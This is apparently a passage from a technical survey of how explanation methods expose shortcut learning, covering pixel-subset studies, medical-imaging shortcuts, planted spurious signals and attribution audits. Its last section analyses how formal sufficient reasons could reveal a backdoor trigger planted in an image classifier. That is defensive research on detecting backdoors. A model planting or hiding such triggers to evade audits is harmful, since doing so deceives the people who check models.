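2. Restore the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches τ.

Masking any single pixel in the resulting subset lowers the confidence below τ. A smaller subset may still exist, because confidence can fall and then rise again as more pixels are masked. Confidence can also fall below τ without changing the predicted class. A pixel may be in the subset only because masking it lowers the confidence from 0.991 to 0.989, which is weaker evidence than a changed decision.

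To find more subsets for the same input, the program masks the first one and searches the remaining features, so the subsets never overlap. Two reasons for the salesman's predicted income both included education, so a collection built this way could include only one of them.

### Clusters in DNA, beer reviews and digits

Carter, Mueller and colleagues pooled their subsets with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that needs only a distance between each pair. They could check the results for networks that predict whether a protein binds to a DNA sequence, because biologists already know many of the binding patterns. For one protein, the subsets formed two clusters, which matched different parts of the known pattern.

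The beer review experiment came closer to a shortcut audit. An LSTM, which reads words in sequence, and a convolutional network, which detects short word patterns, each predicted the reviewer's aroma rating from the review's text. They performed similarly, but clustering their subsets together revealed differences between the networks.

| Typical subsets in the cluster | Share from the LSTM |
|---|---|
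| "delicious" | 0% |
| "very nice" | 0% |
| "rich chocolate", "smells rich" | 20% |
| "oak chocolate", "raisins chocolate" | 33% |
| "complex aroma" | 70% |

The convolutional network had apparently learned to predict a beer's aroma score from praise that wasn't specific to aroma, such as "delicious", which describes taste, and "very nice", which could describe anything. This shortcut, which the network's accuracy did not reveal, presumably works because reviewers who like a beer's taste tend to like its smell too.

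For handwritten fours, a convolutional network's pixel subsets formed connected strokes in a small part of the digit, while a simpler network's subsets were spread over the whole shape. Carter and colleagues infer that the convolutional network would more easily mistake another character with the same stroke for a four.

### Photographs classified from 5% of their pixels

The overinterpretation study used three types of network common at the time. On CIFAR-10, with a threshold of 0.99, the average subset contained 2.2% to 2.5% of the image, or 22 to 26 of its 1,024 pixels. The researchers also kept the 5% of pixels that backward selection had masked last in each image and blanked out the rest. They tested the original networks on these images and trained new networks on them.

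| Training images | Test images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full | full | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| full | selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| full | random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| selected 5% | selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| random 5% | random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

The original networks were nearly as accurate on the selected pixels as on full images, and on average slightly more confident. Random guessing among the ten classes would be right 10% of the time.

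Four people also tried to classify 100 of the images. They got 19.2% right when shown 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with half. People classify about 94% of the full images correctly. Carter and colleagues call it "overinterpretation" when a network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to a person.

The comparison is a little unfair to the people, because the program chose the pixels to suit a network. Pixels can also be meaningless to a viewer without being a shortcut. For example, fifty scattered pixels from a frog's back would be hard to recognise even though they are part of the frog.

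The subsets also depend on how the network's confidence is scaled. Many networks are more confident than their accuracy justifies, and a standard correction rescales the confidence without changing the predicted classes. After this correction, VGG16 classified 23 test images with at least 99% confidence, down from 9,048, and the average subset for those 23 images contained 8.3% of the pixels. For the two ResNets, the average rose only to 2.9% and 3.5%.

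### What did the retrained networks learn?

Carter and colleagues conclude from the retraining experiment that the selected pixels carry real statistical signals in CIFAR-10. But the choice of pixels can carry information too. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a task where the class is which side of the picture an object is on. If a program blanks out the object, a new network can learn the class from the position of the blank area.

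The worst case is when the true label is used to select the features. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that the selected features can then predict the label better than the whole input does. Carter and colleagues avoided this by selecting pixels for the class the network predicted. The choice of pixels could still encode that prediction, which was right about 95% of the time for ResNet18.

Their own results suggest that it did. ResNet20 is 92.5% accurate when trained and tested on full images, but 94.9% accurate when trained and tested on the 5% pixel subsets that a ResNet18 selected. ResNet18 falls from 95.2% on full images to 92.5% on the subsets that a ResNet20 selected. In both cases, the new network is about as accurate as the network that chose the pixels.

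Random pixels cannot leak a prediction in this way. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, an Inception v3 network trained and tested on a random 10% of pixels reached 64.5% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for selected pixels and 77.2% for full images. A tenth of the pixels therefore carries most of the information needed for the task, but this is not evidence of a shortcut, because random pixels form a coarse picture of the whole scene, including the object.

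### The border pixels

An ImageNet photograph at Inception's input size has 89,401 pixels, so backward selection would need about four billion runs of the network to find one subset. Carter and colleagues introduced a faster version, Batched Gradient SIS. It ranks all the remaining pixels at once using the gradient, which estimates how the confidence would change if each pixel faded, and then masks 100 of them. The method took one to two minutes for 32 images. The program still checks that each subset reaches the threshold, but the subsets may be larger than those from the slower search.

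With a threshold of 0.9, the average subset contained 9.1% of the image's pixels. For a pizza, these pixels lay mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. For a giant panda, they included bamboo, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

To pool the subsets, the researchers took 1,000 random images and drew a heatmap of how often each pixel position appeared in their subsets. The pixels were concentrated along the borders, although the object is usually near the centre. So border pixels often help produce a confident decision without the rest of the image. The researchers also describe border pixels as sufficient for training, but they didn't test borders alone, because their retraining experiment used the selected 10% of each image's pixels, wherever those lay.

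Such a heatmap can depend heavily on how the search breaks ties. The CIFAR-10 heatmap for ResNet20 had a cluster of pixels along the bottom edge. When masking any of several pixels left the confidence equally high, the program chose among them by a fixed rule, so the pixels that the rule chose last stayed unmasked in image after image. Carter and colleagues then broke the ties at random by adding a minute amount of noise to the network's output, and on a sample of 1,000 images the remaining pixels were concentrated near the centre.

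They also ran the gradient version on CIFAR-10, where its heatmaps had many edge pixels, unlike those from the original search. The ImageNet heatmap came from the gradient version, so some of its border pattern may also come from the algorithm. Carter and colleagues reply that every subset passed the check, so the heatmaps correctly show what is sufficient. This shows that border pixels can support a decision, but it doesn't measure how often the border matters when the object is also visible. A more direct test would be to replace only the borders of full photographs and count how many decisions change.

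### Do other networks use the same pixels?

One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy. On the same subsets, accuracy was only 25.8% for a second ResNet18 with different initial weights, 27.5% for a VGG16 and 29.2% for a ResNet20. A pooled pattern from one network may therefore not apply to another, even if the two have the same design and training data.

Later studies found large differences between network designs. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) divided each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 squares and searched for minimal sets of squares that preserved 90% of the network's confidence with the rest blurred. They then removed squares from these sets and counted the smaller sets that still preserved at least half of the confidence. They found about 300 per image for ResNet50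 and 7,300 for Swin-T, a transformer. Much of the difference came from how the networks rescale their internal signals, so differences in pooled counts can reflect a network's design as well as the features it uses.

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compared 15 networks, including transformers with up to a billion parameters, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The average sufficient set ranged from 5% of the image for a ConvNeXt network to 25% for an Inception network. Overlap between the sets from the best networks of each design averaged only 0.14 to 0.30, on a scale from 0 (no shared pixels) to 1 (identical sets).

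Carter and colleagues found smaller subsets for misclassified images and suggested that relying on very few pixels leads to mistakes. Kelly and colleagues instead found that misclassified images had larger sets, by 2.6% of the image. The two pixel studies used different data, and Kelly and colleagues required only that the top class stay the same, with no fixed confidence. Until someone explains the difference in results, a small set isn't a reliable warning sign.

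There is better evidence that it helps to make networks use more of the image. When Carter and colleagues randomly blanked out a fifth of the pixels during training and testing, ResNet18's accuracy fell by one point on ordinary images but rose from 75.1% to 80.4% on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted ones. The sufficient subsets also grew. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead mask the regions that matter most to a decision and train the model on the altered images. For a CLIP vision transformer, they report gains of 5.70% on ImageNet and 18.04% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

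### Named parts

Pixel positions are a poor unit for pooling because a bird's head can be anywhere in an image. In *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) translate image regions that are sufficient for the classifier's decision into part labels such as "head" and "wing", which they transfer from a few annotated images to the rest. A greedy algorithm then repeatedly chooses the combination of parts that explains the most images not yet explained. They measure how many decisions on held-out images the resulting list covers.

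The method could reveal a shortcut, because "background" is one of the labels. But when Rathore and Tadepalli extended it to spatial relations, such as "head above body", they removed those involving the background, saying they gave no meaningful insight, and this lowered coverage. An auditor would want to examine the removed relations first.

### Text classifiers with a formal guarantee

*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) proves that a set of words, the explanation, is sufficient for a network's decision about whether a text is positive or negative. The network receives each word as a short list of numbers, its embedding. The decision stays the same when the other words are replaced by any embeddings within a box around those of their nearest neighbours. Without this limit on replacements, the explanation would usually be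 the whole text.

For film reviews, the sampling method Anchors found sets of words that preserved the classifier's decision in 99.6% of samples on average, but only 12.5% of those sets preserved it throughout the box, as a formal explanation is guaranteed to do.

La Malfa and colleagues test whether a decision depends on protected words by using the solver to search for an explanation that excludes them. If none exists, the decision is biased, as in Darwiche and Hirth's theorem, but this result holds only within the box of allowed perturbations. For one review that named the actor Salma Hayek and the director Julie Taymor, every explanation of the network's decision included a proper name. For a text that began "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida", the solver could find no explanation without "Derrida".

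The box also contains embeddings that don't correspond to any word, so the change that alters the decision may not produce a real sentence. The auditor can check by substituting other names and running the network again.

La Malfa and colleagues did not pool their results. They explained 40 texts per dataset and chose some for their extreme or tricky wording, so the share of biased decisions in this sample would not estimate the share among ordinary reviews. Pooling this test would take fairly little computation, since it needs only one query per text to check whether all the unprotected words together are sufficient for the prediction. But the networks had at most 20,000 parameters, far fewer than current language models.

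### Vision-language models

To test sufficiency in models that answer questions about pictures, researchers have removed the relevant part of the picture. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes wrong answers that three models, including Qwen3-VL, gave with over 99% confidence and that barely changed after this removal. The wording of the question may largely determine these answers, so an auditor would have to include words as well as image regions among the features.

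A model's support for its answer can also fall without the answer changing. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) used 149 questions whose correct answer was "yes". Altering the picture often left the answer the same but lowered the model's support for it, and removing the picture brought the average support close to the point where the answer would change. A search that only checks whether the answer stays the same would miss drops in support that are too small to change it.

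Models are unreliable when asked which evidence they need, though asking them would be much quicker than searching for sufficient sets. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, asked ten vision-language models whether the available text or image was sufficient and whether the missing one would change their answer. They then supplied the missing input and compared the results with the models' predictions. The models tended to overstate how sufficient the available evidence was.

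## What does the evidence from medical imaging show?

A medical image contains traces of the scanner, the hospital and the way staff positioned the patient, and any of these can predict disease in the available data. Three studies, one each on pneumonia, hip fractures and COVID-19, found classifiers using such shortcuts. In all three, the decisive evidence came from changing the data. Only the COVID-19 study used explanations of the suspect classifier to find out what to change.

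### Pneumonia, hip fractures and COVID-19

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

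A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH reached 0.931 on new images from the two sources combined, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It reached 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, so much of the 0.931 came from telling the two sources apart. Ranking patients by hospital, without looking at their images, was enough to reach 0.861.

A model can score lower at another hospital for reasons other than a shortcut, such as different patients or labelling. Zech and colleagues therefore built five training sets of 20,000 patients that had the same overall rate of pneumonia and differed only in how the cases were split between the two sources.

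| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the source predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on images from the same sources, and they did worse in Indiana whenever the sources' pneumonia rates were unequal. Only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the last column is uncertain by about 0.1 either way, but that uncertainty is too small to explain the gaps of more than 0.2 in the first two rows.

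The study's heat maps also explain a separate network, one that identifies the hospital, and they highlight the metal tokens that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side. The network did not need the tokens, though. When Zech and colleagues divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 35.7 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. These results show which cues were available to the pneumonia networks, but not which ones they used.

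Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, describe a network that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. The same image features could predict 19 other variables, including the scanner model (AUC 1.00). To find out how much these variables mattered, the researchers changed the test data so that the controls resembled the fracture patients in more and more ways.

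| How the controls resembled the fracture patients | AUC |
|---|---|
| Random controls | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also hospital variables, such as scanner and department | 0.52 |

With the most closely matched controls, the network did no better than chance, so it had been detecting fractures through cues associated with these variables. The experiment doesn't show which of the variables were involved. It also depends on good records, since an auditor who knew only the patients' age and sex would have found nothing wrong.

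Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on an earlier hip-fracture model by Gale and colleagues, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. That is encouraging, but they had fewer variables to match on. Gale's system also cropped each radiograph to the hip joint before classifying it, which may have removed markers near the edge.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined a common way of building COVID-19 classifiers. Developers took positive images from one source, mainly figures in publications and websites, and negative images from another, such as the NIH. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly. Networks trained this way lost half their predictive performance on radiographs from Spain. Neither simpler models nor a stricter definition of a positive case improved the results.

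Attribution maps, which suggest what parts of an image a network uses, often highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, arrows, image corners and the diaphragm. In a second method, a network trained to turn negative images into convincing positive ones changed the markers and borders as well as the lungs.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The positive image's marker multiplied the negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. The negative image's marker divided the positive image's odds by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Four of these had a larger effect than the marker on the negative image, and none had a larger effect on the positive image. Moving the shoulders in another negative image to the upper corners, where they tended to be in positive images,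 multiplied the odds by about 700.

In this study, the researchers used the maps to form hypotheses and the edits to test them, as in the SpRAy study of tagged horse photographs. Testing on external data alone would not have been enough, because a shortcut may also work at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at hospitals they had not seen in training. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A classifier that relied on the tube might do well at every hospital but miss the patients who still needed one.

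An auditor can also check the data for shortcuts before examining any model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses "detective" networks, each meant to respond to one kind of shortcut, and tests whether they can separate COVID-19 images from the rest. They could do this using sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets compiled by medical professionals. A model trained on COVIDx could therefore have used those shortcuts, but the test doesn't show whether any particular model did. A negative result applies only to the shortcuts for which there is a detective.

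### Planted signals in hand, knee and dog images

DeGrave and colleagues had good reason to suspect the markers because they knew the images came from different sources. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

Researchers added artificial signals to three sets of images: hand radiographs labelled by stage of bone development, knee radiographs, and photographs of dogs labelled by breed. The signals were a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each signal appeared with only one class. For example, they added the tag only to the hand radiographs of children before puberty.

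To confirm that a model had learned the signal, they added it to images that the model assigned to other classes. The spurious score is the share of those images that the model then moves to the signal's class:

$$\text{score} = \Pr\big(\kappa(\mathbf{x}^{+}) = c \,\big|\, \kappa(\mathbf{x}) \neq c\big)$$

Here **x**⁺ is the image **x** with the signal added, and c is the class that the signal accompanied in training. The radiograph classifier (O ∧ E) ∨ T would score 1 for the tag because adding the tag changes all 50 negative decisions. The classifier O ∧ E would score 0. Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for a signal and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

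#### What the attribution maps showed

They then compared attribution maps from spurious and normal models using structural similarity, on which identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. They regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The comparisons were:

- **Known signal:** the spurious model's map of an image with the signal, against an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high score is good.
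- **Unknown signal:** the two models' maps of an image without the signal. A high score is bad, because the spurious model's map then looks normal.
- **False alarm:** the two models' maps of an image with the signal. A high score is bad, because the normal model then appears to use the signal.
- **False alarm against the ideal:** the normal model's map of an image with the signal, against the ideal map for the spurious model. A high score is again bad.

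The results for the hospital tag were:

| Images and method | Known signal | Unknown signal | False alarm | False alarm against the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Hand, SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Hand, integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Hand, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Knee, gradient | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
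| Knee, SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Knee, integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Knee, guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Dogs, SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Dogs, integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Dogs, guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The maps usually highlighted the tag when a model relied on it, but they also often highlighted it when the model didn't. In the worst case, the gradient maps of dogs, the normal model's maps resembled the ideal map more (0.76) than the spurious model's maps did (0.71). An auditor who saw the tag highlighted in such a map could not conclude that the model relied on it.

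The results for unknown signals are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the shortcut when the signal is absent from the image. But for three of the four methods the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, so the two models' maps did differ. Maps from two normal models with different initial weights might differ just as much, and without that baseline we can't tell from the scores whether the methods detected the shortcut.

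All the attribution methods struggled to reveal the blurred background, even when it was the known signal. TCAV, which measures how much a model's output depends on user-defined concepts, also struggled to reveal it. TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes if the user tested for them, and it gave fewer false alarms. If the user tested only medically relevant concepts, its results for spurious and normal models were too similar to tell apart.

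#### The study with 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model. One group knew that the model might rely on spurious signals, and the other, blinded group did not. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions. The table gives the median answers.

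| Explanation | Normal model, blinded | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, blinded | Spurious model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No method led the blinded participants to reject the spurious models. Each type of explanation lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Influential training images gave the same median for normal models, so they seem to have made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart. Only the informed participants who saw TCAV scores rejected the spurious models.

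### Can a program detect what people miss?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that explanations contain more information about shortcuts than these results suggest. They first show that the similarity scores can be misleading. On simple images with a planted stripe, an ideal map scored 1.000 for a known signal, but a map of pure noise scored 0.965. For an unknown signal, the ideal map scored 0.991 and the noise map 0.996. This weakens the conclusions from the table of similarity scores, but not those from the study with people, which didn't use these scores.

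Their alternative is to train a classifier to do the auditor's job. For each planted signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. A classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, then predicted whether each explanation from the remaining 60 models came from one that relied on the signal. The divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on those predictions, so guessing gives 0.5.

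| Images and planted signal | Attribution maps | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Flat shapes, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Flat shapes, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3D shapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3D shapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3D shapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

For the 3D shapes, attribution maps were enough to reach at least 98% accuracy, even on images that lacked the signal and belonged to classes that had never had it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would alert a person.

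The two studies are compatible. Cardozo and colleagues' classifier needed 140 training models whose status was already known and which had the same signal as the models it judged. An auditor who could build such a collection would already know which shortcut to test for, and could just add it to some images and run the suspect model on them. The experiments also used computer-generated shapes, not medical images. The result is useful for pooling because it shows that comparing many models can reveal differences nobody would notice in a single map. This supports explaining a reference model along with the suspect one, although a difference between the two wouldn't show which shortcut had caused it.

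### When one dataset contains several shortcuts

If the auditor has a particular attribute in mind, such as sex or hospital, a more targeted comparison is possible. OSCAR, the method in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), compares attribution maps from three models:

- the audited model, which predicts the disease
- a reference model, which predicts the disease but learned from data in which the attribute and the disease are roughly unrelated
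- an attribute model, which predicts the attribute from the same balanced data

The idea is that if the audited model uses the attribute as a shortcut, its maps should resemble the attribute model's maps in ways that the reference model's maps can't explain. OSCAR pools the maps over the whole dataset before comparing them. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, compare them for each image first, in four steps:

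1. Divide each map into a grid, average the attribution in each cell and rank the cells. This gives three lists of ranks: **u** for the audited model, **v** for the attribute model and **w** for the reference model.
2. Fit **u** and **v** each as a linear function of **w**, and keep the residuals, which are the parts that **w** doesn't predict.
3. Correlate the two sets of residuals. The result is a partial correlation, which serves as the image's shortcut score:

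$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathbf{r}_{u|w},\, \mathbf{r}_{v|w}\big)$$

4. Record how much each cell contributes to the correlation, and group images with similar patterns of contributions.

A corresponding score for the legitimate task compares the audited and reference models after removing what the attribute model predicts. The grouping uses both patterns. Achara and colleagues tried K-means, which puts each image in one group, and non-negative matrix factorisation, which lets an image belong partly to several groups.

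To see why the timing of the pooling matters, suppose that half of the radiographs have a marker in the left corner and half in the right, and that the audited model always ranks the marker first and the lung second out of four regions.

| Region | Rank, left marker | Rank, right marker | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left corner | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Right corner | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Lung | 2 | 2 | 2 |
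| Elsewhere | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The lung ranks first in the average, even though a marker ranks first in every image. Grouping the images before averaging would keep the two corners where the markers appear separate. Sufficient reasons could also rank the lung above the markers if the auditor counted them by pixel position.

#### Results on three kinds of medical image

Achara and colleagues built a shortcut into each training set. In CheXpert, a collection of chest radiographs, 90% of the training images with fluid around the lung came from women and 90% of those without it came from men. In Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph nodes, tumours were associated with certain medical centres. In ISIC 2019, a collection of photographs of skin lesions, melanoma was associated with one of two sources.

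The CheXpert maps were the clearest. Contributions to the shortcut score lay around the breast shadow and below the lungs, while contributions to the task score lay in the lungs. In some groups, the ten most typical images were all of women, and in others they were all of men. For Camelyon17, both kinds of contribution were mostly spread over the whole image. For ISIC 2019, the shortcut regions varied and sometimes overlapped the lesion.

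The groups also helped locate errors. Achara and colleagues formed them on half the test images, then used each group's error rate to rank the other half. In all three datasets, the top fifth of the ranking contained substantially more than a fifth of the errors.

To check whether the maps showed what the models were using, the researchers masked an eighth of each image and measured the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups. They also tried weakening the shortcut regions and strengthening the task regions inside the network. The table shows how many percentage points each change reduced the gap by when they used the maps for groups. Negative numbers mean the gap grew.

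| Data and network | Original gap | Shortcut regions masked | Random regions masked | Internal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, ResNet50 | 41.4 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 0.1 |
| CheXpert, transformer | 36.9 | 7.3 | −23.2 | 12.8 |
| Camelyon17, ResNet50 | 39.8 | −9.7 | −1.9 | 3.5 |
| Camelyon17, transformer | 31.6 | −7.9 | −4.3 | 3.1 |
| ISIC 2019, ResNet50 | 25.0 | −2.2 | −15.2 | 1.0 |
| ISIC 2019, transformer | 38.2 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 7.4 |

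The evidence is strongest for the CheXpert transformer, where masking the shortcut regions narrowed the gap and masking random ones widened it. For the CheXpert ResNet50, random masking worked about as well as masking the shortcut. On Camelyon17, masking the shortcut regions widened the gap. Achara and colleagues suggest that differences in staining, colour and scanner affect the whole image in this dataset, so masking regions cannot remove them. Repeating the internal change five times narrowed the gap by 20.3 points for the CheXpert transformer, but by only 6.6 points for the one trained on Camelyon17.

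Unlike SpRAy, the method needs a known attribute and labels for it, to train the attribute model and balance the reference data. Achara and colleagues warn that a cell can contribute to the shortcut score because both models rank it lower than expected, so a high contribution doesn't prove that the model uses that part of the image.

The OSCAR paper recommends retraining a model with balanced data or counterexamples until its shortcut correlation falls below a set threshold. This is reasonable if developers change the data, but the score is based on attribution maps, so it can be a poor target if they train the maps directly. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) compared the two approaches on pictures of clothing with planted shortcuts, some modelled on medical artefacts. Training a network to produce maps that focused on the clothing increased the share of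 attribution there by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Using the outline of the clothing to alter the training images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

### What follows for formal reasons?

Researchers have computed formal sufficient reasons on medical data, but for small problems. Examples include Yu and colleagues' 15 shrunken chest radiographs, Gorji and Rubin's decision tree for head injuries, and Sonna and colleagues' mental health survey. Of these three studies, only the mental health study tested whether decisions across a whole dataset depended on a suspect feature.

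The pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues are far larger and take images of 224 × 224 pixels, so deletion would need 50,176 solver queries per image, one for each pixel. At one second per query, finding a single reason would take 14 hours, and finding the 738 reasons needed to estimate a frequency within five percentage points would take 14 months on one machine. One second is optimistic, since many queries for a large MNIST network were still unresolved after a minute.

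Whole-space reasons, if they were feasible to compute, would avoid the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found, because such reasons can't include a pixel that never affects the output. The reasons for some "normal" models might still correctly include tag pixels, because a spurious score just below 0.1 means that adding the tag changes almost one decision in ten.

Formal reasons could also reveal a model's reliance on a tag from images that don't have one. If adding a tag to an empty corner would change the decision, the other pixels are not sufficient for that decision, so every reason must include at least one pixel from the area the tag would cover. For a model with a spurious score above 0.85, this holds for more than 85% of the images that it assigns to other classes. The reasons must be guaranteed over the full range of pixel values, as in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint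 Simplification*, not just over small changes, as in *FAME*.

However, the corner might not stand out. Neural networks can be sensitive to artificial patterns in many parts of an image, so whole-space reasons could include pixels from almost anywhere in it. The corner pixel could also differ between images. An auditor would therefore have to count reasons by region and compare the counts with those for a reference model.

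Shortcuts that affect the whole image are harder to detect. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) points out that the features in formal explanations of images are typically single pixels, and no single pixel represents blur or staining. Pooling could also make such a shortcut look unimportant. In Zech and colleagues' images, about 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital. If each of those regions were a sufficient reason by itself, and there were no other reasons, each would have a formal feature attribution of only 1/36, or about 0.03, and masking any one of them would not change the prediction.

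A proof of sufficiency also wouldn't help a reader who doesn't recognise a shortcut, which was the blinded participants' difficulty. The only explanations that led people to reject a spurious model used named concepts, and those people knew there might be something to find. Sufficient reasons can also use concepts, but they could include "hospital tag" only if someone had already added it to the vocabulary.

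## Can pooled explanations reveal a backdoor?

An attacker who plants a backdoor keeps the trigger secret, so an auditor usually has only clean images. An attribution map can't highlight a trigger that isn't in the image, and averaging thousands of maps doesn't change that. Whole-space reasons avoid this problem because their guarantee also covers images that contain the trigger.

### Why the reasons for clean images mention the trigger

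Suppose that a trigger consists of a set P of features with fixed values **τ**, and that it forces a target class t on every input:

$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}: \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in P} (x_i = \tau_i)\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = t$$

If the model assigns a clean image **v** to a class other than t, any sufficient reason S for that decision must contain at least one trigger feature, at a clean value that the trigger would overwrite. Inserting the trigger changes only the features in P whose values in **v** differ from **τ**. If S contained none of these, the edited image would still match **v** on all of S and would keep its class, which contradicts the fact that the trigger forces class t.

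This is a case of the duality with contrastive explanations, since the overwritten features can change the decision.

The hospital tag is such a trigger, because the classifier (O ∧ E) ∨ T outputs "disease" whenever the tag is present. Suppose the auditor has only the 60 untagged radiographs. The 50 negative ones have the reasons {O, T} and {E, T}, so each of these reasons includes the absence of a tag, although the auditor has never seen a tag. The ten positive images have only the reason {O, E}, because the argument doesn't apply to images already in the target class.

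An auditor should therefore pool the reasons separately for each predicted class. With ten classes, the trigger would affect the reasons for nine of them, and the exception would suggest which class the attacker had chosen.

### How the signal gets lost

The tag is a single feature, but a small square trigger might cover nine pixels. Each reason needs to contain only one of the nine, so a trigger pixel may appear in as few as 11% of the reasons on average. Ordinary pixels can easily appear more often than that, because changes almost anywhere in an image can affect a neural network's output. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues limited the search to 100 seconds per MNIST image, and the resulting sets contained an average of 204 of the 784 pixels, or 26%. Some of those pixels stayed only because time ran out. But the sets guaranteed the prediction only against small changes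 to each pixel, and a guarantee over the whole input space usually needs more pixels.

Counting patches instead of pixels helps a little, since every reason must include part of the trigger's patch. But if each pixel had an independent 26% chance of being in a reason, 93% of reasons would include part of a harmless 3 × 3 patch too. A few hundred reasons could distinguish that 93% from the trigger's 100%, but in practice reasons concentrate in some parts of the image, so many harmless patches would also reach 100%.

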